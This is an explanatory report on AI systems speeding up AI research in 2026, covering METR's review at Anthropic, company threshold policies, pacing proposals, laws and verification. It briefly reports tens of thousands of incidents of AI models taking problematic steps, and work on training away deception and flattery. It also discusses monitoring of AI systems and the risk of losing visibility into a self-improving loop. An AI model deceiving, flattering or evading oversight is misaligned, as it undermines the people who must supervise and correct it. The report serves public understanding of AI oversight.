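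Discoveries of security flaws accelerated sharply in 2026. The OpenSSL project, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had disclosed 39 flaws by early August, compared with 6 in all of 2025. AI systems found 18 of them and may have found 9 more. The number of flaws that attackers exploited rose much less, which suggests that many of the newly found flaws matter little or that attackers have not yet caught up.

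Mathematics had also accelerated, though Cunningham and Rush found it hard to say by how much. Submissions of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July, but not every paper contains a discovery. In 2026 AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, but Cunningham and Rush considered this only weak evidence of acceleration.

The third result, and the most relevant to takeoff, is that none of the seven measures of algorithmic efficiency Cunningham and Rush followed showed a clear change of pace. The chess program Stockfish gained about 50 rating points a year, as it had for over a decade. Gurobi, a commercial program for scheduling and similar problems, became 13%, 9%, 13% and then less than 1% faster in its yearly releases between 2022 and 2025. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI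 systems were credited with five contributions, which accounted for a fairly small part of the progress.

This was puzzling because AI agents are best at optimising a program for a fixed score. If AI were transforming that kind of research, the contest to train a language model should have been among the first places to show it. Cunningham and Rush suggested several explanations. People may have spent far more on using AI to find security flaws than on using it to improve chess programs, and some problems may have little room left for improvement.

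A third explanation, which would reconcile these results with METR's later findings at Anthropic, is that hobbyists in a public contest may not be representative of a leading company's researchers. AI companies have strong reasons to keep better training methods to themselves, and they use more capable models than the public can. Anthropic has also limited how much its released Fable 5 model will help outsiders build frontier AI systems. The public series still show that AI good enough to transform one field of discovery can leave another almost unchanged. But they end in August, and they can't rule out an acceleration in private.

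### Surprise among safety researchers

Safety researchers had spent years warning that AI might accelerate its own development, but many had not expected to see it so soon. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Cotra called METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years.

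Mowshowitz found their reaction more surprising. Six weeks earlier, in the document that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) had announced in September that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Company leaders had also been warning publicly that AI was speeding up their research.

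The safety researchers had some reason to discount these statements. AI companies benefit when investors believe that progress is accelerating, the staff surveys were unreliable, and developers in METR's own trial had overestimated what AI did for them. OpenAI had also cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep up with its figures for code and experiments. But discounting the statements led Greenblatt and METR's team to underestimate the pace. METR now says that a figure as low as 1.3 would not surprise it, and 1.3 was the top of Greenblatt's range. Their underestimate is hard to reconcile with the complaint that safety researchers exaggerate how fast AI is moving.

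## 2023 to 2026: what companies and governments did in response

By late 2026 AI companies were warning the public about self-improvement while working to bring it about, so asking whether anyone listened is not enough. A warning can fail because people don't hear it, don't believe it, believe it but carry on as before, or change too little to matter.

People who feared a fast takeoff have mainly asked for four things: safety research done in advance, warning when self-improvement begins, a working way to slow down, and cooperation instead of a race. Almost everyone who builds AI has heard these requests, but how far they believe in each one and act on it varies a good deal.

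### What the public warnings asked for

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. No leading company paused, and within four months Musk had announced his own AI company, xAI. The letter gave companies no way to check that their rivals had stopped, so even an executive who agreed with it had little reason to pause first.

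Disbelief doesn't explain the refusal very well. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Like the Asilomar principle on self-improving systems, the statement committed them to nothing specific.

By 2026 some of the warnings came from the companies themselves. When Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* in June, Fortune (2026) described it as a call for an industry-wide pause from a company about to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Anthropic's wording was more conditional. In a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the company wrote that slowing the technology down "would likely be a good thing" if the world could do so effectively. CFR's commentary agreed with the warning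 but argued that Anthropic had understated how hard such a powerful technology would be to control.

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the United States government to support an international effort to build tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A 2023 letter had called for an immediate stop. The employees wanted governments to make stopping possible first, which addresses the earlier letter's main practical weakness but takes longer.

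The paper by Chan and colleagues, published in September, has an unusual list of authors. Its 22 names include three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour (Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Barto), along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Eric Horvitz, now Microsoft's chief scientific officer, is also on it. In 2009 he had chaired the AAAI panel that wanted to reassure the public about an intelligence explosion. He and his co-authors now think that AI research "might soon trigger one", though they stress how uncertain this is. They ask policymakers for three things:

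- Visibility. Companies would report standard figures to governments and outside auditors, such as how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve and what slows them down. They would also report how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers, because economists need this to estimate returns to research effort. Inspectors might work inside the companies, as they do at American nuclear plants.
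- Ways to steer and constrain an explosion. Governments could require safety measures before a company continues, or limit how much AI's abilities may rise in a given period. They would prepare to pause particular research work in data centres and to verify international agreements.
- Preparation. Governments would write emergency plans, stock medical defences, and set up safeguards against officials who might misuse very capable AI.

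The paper calls all three priorities urgent, but it presents most of the specific measures only as things policymakers "should consider". That mild wording probably made it easier for people from rival companies to sign, as it had with the 2015 open letter. It also means a government could say it had followed the advice after studying every measure and adopting none.

### Safety research that was meant to come first

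Yudkowsky wanted researchers to solve the safety problem before anyone needed the solution. OpenAI adopted a similar goal in July 2023, when it formed a Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated safety researcher. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its two leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

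Companies now talk more about safety research keeping pace with AI than about finishing that research before AI advances. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained other models to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and breaches of privacy. It searched the literature, proposed methods and training data, and tested the results. For each kind of failure, it found a fix that improved the scores without making the models less capable.

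If AI can speed up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else, researchers in a fast takeoff would have less time but might still get as much useful work done. That hope is reasonable, but these experiments support only part of it, because all ten failures already had benchmarks. Anthropic acknowledges that the success of alignment research, unlike known failures, is enormously difficult to measure, and the failures that matter most in a takeoff may be ones that nobody yet knows how to score.

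The state of this work has not reassured outside reviewers. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 risk report, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree with "low", but mainly because the models were not yet able to do much worse. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or its alignment training. Their main reason for agreeing will weaken as models improve, and in a fast takeoff it would weaken quickly.

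Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, and that most of these incidents caused no known harm.

### Where the companies drew their lines

Companies have done more to meet the request for notice than any other request. Since 2023, the leading companies have published safety frameworks that describe dangerous levels of AI ability and what the company will do if its models reach them. The three best known are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. All three treat automated AI research as a separate danger because it could make every other danger arrive sooner.

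| Framework | Threshold for what AI can do | Threshold for how fast AI improves |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | All the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 average, in one year |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer. "Critical": a superhuman research scientist | "Critical": a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
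| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | All the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Substantially faster than in the past, because of AI |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | All the work of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at competitive cost | Two years of progress in one year, with AI a substantial cause |

The same event could cross one company's threshold without crossing another's. If AI doubled the pace of progress, it would cross Anthropic's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's, depending on how Google DeepMind interprets "substantially". It would still fall far short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for speed, which requires progress five times as fast.

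OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development at the "Critical" threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, promised to pause training whenever the company's models outgrew its safety measures. The July 2026 version lists what the company plans to do by itself, and separately recommends stricter measures for the whole industry. As Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic writes of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

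Anthropic also changed its thresholds. The first one was an AI that could replace a single junior researcher in the 2024 version, and an AI that could replace the entire research staff in the 2026 version. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicted that companies would keep changing thresholds as they crossed them. A company that writes, interprets and revises its own rules can always do this, and no outsider can overrule it.

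Part of the change had a good reason behind it, though. The junior-researcher test was a poor guide to takeoff, because AI could do most of a junior researcher's job without speeding up research much, or double the pace of research while still being unable to do some small part of the job. METR had criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up a great deal before AI automated all of it. A test that measures the pace of progress addresses that criticism directly.

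The 2024 policy compared the new pace with an average of past years, while the 2026 policy compares it with the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic achieved before AI contributed much, as Cotra explains. Suppose a company's models gained 10 points a year on some index until new training methods, developed by people, raised this to 14. If AI then raises it to 20, the pace is double the older figure but only about 1.4 times the newer one. The stricter baseline makes the company less likely to mistake a human discovery for the start of self-improvement. It also delays the alarm, because every advance that people make raises the pace that AI has to double.

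### Anthropic's "twice as fast" test

Anthropic had trouble making this judgement even before it changed the test. In February 2026 it argued, partly from a staff survey, that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's reviewers agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument. They found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no", and wrote that they would probably have disagreed with the report if they had had nothing else to rely on. They accepted its conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests and the absence of any report that the model had automated an important field.

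Anthropic then returned to the question in five documents between August and November.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Risk report | AI has sped up progress, but by less than a factor of two |
| October 26 | Prospectus for investors | Anthropic might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| November 2 | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
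| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) introduced the updated threshold in August and concluded that the company had not reached it, though with less confidence than in the previous report, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The private version was less definite than the public one, although Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

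METR called it only plausible that the July models had crossed the early-warning threshold, and Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not. Cotra judged in early November that Anthropic had now crossed it, based on METR's separate finding that the pace had doubled.

Four days after her essay, Anthropic agreed. It based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. This is compatible with the previous day's system card, which covered only one existing model. The policy allows such a decision because the company only has to "observe or expect" a doubling. This is a sensible rule for an early warning. Test scores come months after the research that produced the model, so a company that waits for them will always find out late.

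The weakness is that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's expectation. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. It had required METR to omit the company's forecasts for those models, among other material, from the published assessment. Zinner could find no separate announcement of the decision on the company's website. Investors and the public learned of it from an amendment to a legal filing.

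Even so, the threshold partly worked. Anthropic defined it in advance, let outsiders examine the evidence, and declared that it had been crossed while the acceleration was still moderate. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) brought METR's version of the news to general readers on the day it came out. Yudkowsky had claimed in 2017 that nothing would serve as a fire alarm for advanced AI. The threshold was an attempt to build one, but an alarm is useful only if people have already agreed how to respond to it.

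Anthropic had agreed mostly to watch more closely. Its policy describes an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company records all critical AI development and uses AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by both staff and AI systems. The company also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models are aligned, and better methods of finding jailbreaks. None of these measures requires it to stop or slow AI development. After declaring the threshold met, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

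### An alarm for something the companies want

Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to bring about the event these thresholds are supposed to detect. OpenAI has said it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", its core business plan. On his reading, Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed.

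The prospectus also warns that as Claude speeds up the company's work, Anthropic "may lose visibility" into processes that could then become difficult for any person or group to understand and control. A prospectus has to list risks, so the warning proves little about how worried the company is. But disbelief is not the problem here, because Anthropic's staff had seen the evidence, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported as early as May that the company saw early signs of AI speeding up its own development. A company can believe that automated research is dangerous and still pursue it if it also believes that a less careful rival would get there first.

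That belief makes each company's caution depend on the others. Withholding a product does not help much, because a company can use a model for research without selling it. In August, Anthropic said it had no plan to release Model 2, its name for a model more powerful than Mythos 5, but it was not slowing development more broadly. Keeping such a model private protects the public from some kinds of misuse, but it does not weaken the feedback loop inside the company and could strengthen it slightly by leaving more chips for research.

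### What the law requires inside a company

Most AI laws concern products that people can use. In a takeoff driven by automated research, a company might use the important systems internally for months before anyone outside hears of them.

California was the first American state to deal directly with the risks of AI developers using their own models internally. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessments of internal-use risks, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes broadly similar duties and gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident.

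In the European Union, a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how companies can comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable general models. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the things companies should consider when assessing risk. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and its requirements for models that are never released are less clear.

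A company could obey all three sets of rules without telling any government how fast its research is going. California's law, for example, defines a catastrophic risk by the deaths or damage that a single incident could cause, so the definition does not cover a doubling in the pace of research. Chan and colleagues conclude that the existing rules either inadequately cover AI research inside companies or fail to specify which figures companies must report. Some companies publish such figures voluntarily, but each chooses its own, and they are hard to compare.

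The most informative outside check so far, METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, therefore depended on the company's permission. In October, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its misalignment risks, but it removed nothing. It did redact most of the evidence behind METR's assessment of research speed. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing more access than the law requires, but it could withdraw that access, and a company with more to hide would not have offered it.

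Mowshowitz therefore endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then read the full assessment without publishing details that would help other developers. This would address Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions, but it would give the government information about only one company.

### Attempts to slow down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he used to think careful investment in safety was enough, but that companies now had to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up" (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, neither of whom had joined the 2023 call for a pause, supported him, as did Elon Musk.

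*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed on November 30 with proposals for legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and audits, and give evaluators working inside the company much the same access as employees. The government could block a training run that was too dangerous. Amodei also proposed that a company that builds a much stronger model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls this a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei opposes a general pause.

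The speed limit sets a minimum generation time, the quantity Ord singles out in his growth model. This rules out the most extreme takeoffs, in which one generation follows another within days, and gives evaluators time to examine each model before it shapes its successor. It would do less to slow a moderate explosion. In the earlier worked example, a three-month wait between improvements delayed a thousandfold gain in efficiency by less than a year. The wait would probably matter more if it were added to a long training run, and less if a company could split one large improvement into several that were each just small enough to avoid it.

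Anthropic also acted without waiting for a law. It delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

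These steps go further than the prospectus had suggested. In October, Mowshowitz had understood the company to mean that it would accept outside evaluators but would not slow down alone. A month later it clearly changed its behaviour by slowing down alone, even though this put it at some disadvantage.

It is much less clear that the change is large enough. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay lasts six weeks, so on this estimate about 94% of it makes no difference to the date. Much of the company's work can continue in the meantime, because its researchers and AI agents can still run smaller experiments and apply what they learn when the large run begins. The delay also doesn't bind other companies.

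Like the group's other forecasts, the estimate comes from a model that depends heavily on the group's own judgement. It also measures only time, so the delay could be more useful than the estimate shows if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a serious weakness in its security. But the delay would do very little to slow a takeoff, and a much longer one by a single company would mostly let its competitors catch up.

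The US government has also acted, mainly through voluntary agreements. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. His administration calls all AI "super intelligence." Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

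Auditors could supply some of the information that Chan and colleagues want if the standards require them to examine research speed. The commitments with dates cover staff, audits and controls, and none limits how fast a company may improve its models. Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block a training run, and a voluntary accord does not give it that power.

### Capture, delay and verification

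David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture means an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, often by making compliance too expensive for newcomers. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic was proposing rules for its own market, and large companies can afford auditors and safety teams far more easily than small ones.

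Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares the suspicion about motives but draws the opposite conclusion. He notes that when Amodei called for a slowdown, his company was already winning the race and was preparing to sell shares on the basis of a market it valued at $30 trillion. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives push companies towards recklessness, and sees this as a reason for regulation that the industry does not design or control.

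Whether the charge fits depends on the rule. Compulsory audits would probably favour big companies unless the law exempted small ones. A speed limit that applied only to models well beyond the existing frontier would instead hold back the leader while its followers caught up. The speed limit is the part of the plan most relevant to a takeoff, and the part Anthropic would have least reason to propose out of self-interest as long as it stays ahead. Chan and colleagues also warn that the government could use badly designed powers to slow every company except a favourite.

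Delay also does harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and if AI could bring medical advances forward by a decade, each year of waiting would lead to many preventable deaths. This is a strong argument against slowing down for its own sake. It is weaker against a short delay that makes a dangerous system safer, since a catastrophe would destroy the benefits too. But nobody can say in advance how much safer a given delay will make a system. Six months in which companies only stockpile chips might achieve nothing, or even make the eventual takeoff faster.

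Even people who accept these drawbacks may doubt that anyone could enforce a slowdown. Vinge expected competition to defeat any ban when he wrote in 1993, and so did Chalmers's audience at West Point later. Since then the industry has come to depend on enormous data centres, which are easier to find than an individual programmer. Inspectors can see the buildings and the power lines, and governments can keep track of many of the chips.

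Automated research is harder to police than a large training run. Companies can use the same chips to answer customers' questions, test a new training method or run thousands of automated researchers, and these uses look much alike from outside. If better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, a limit on the size of training runs will also become less effective each year. An agreement would have to cover what companies do with their chips as well as how many they have, and governments would have to verify compliance without stealing one another's secrets.

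Chan and colleagues want governments to develop tools for this before they need them, and to start with smaller steps such as sharing information about incidents. The 1,100 employees had asked for the same kind of tools in July. Few companies or countries will agree to slow down if they cannot check on their rivals, and few will pay for the means of checking without an agreement to enforce. An evaluator inside Anthropic can count the experiments its AI agents run each day, but an inspector outside a foreign data centre can learn little more than how much electricity it uses.
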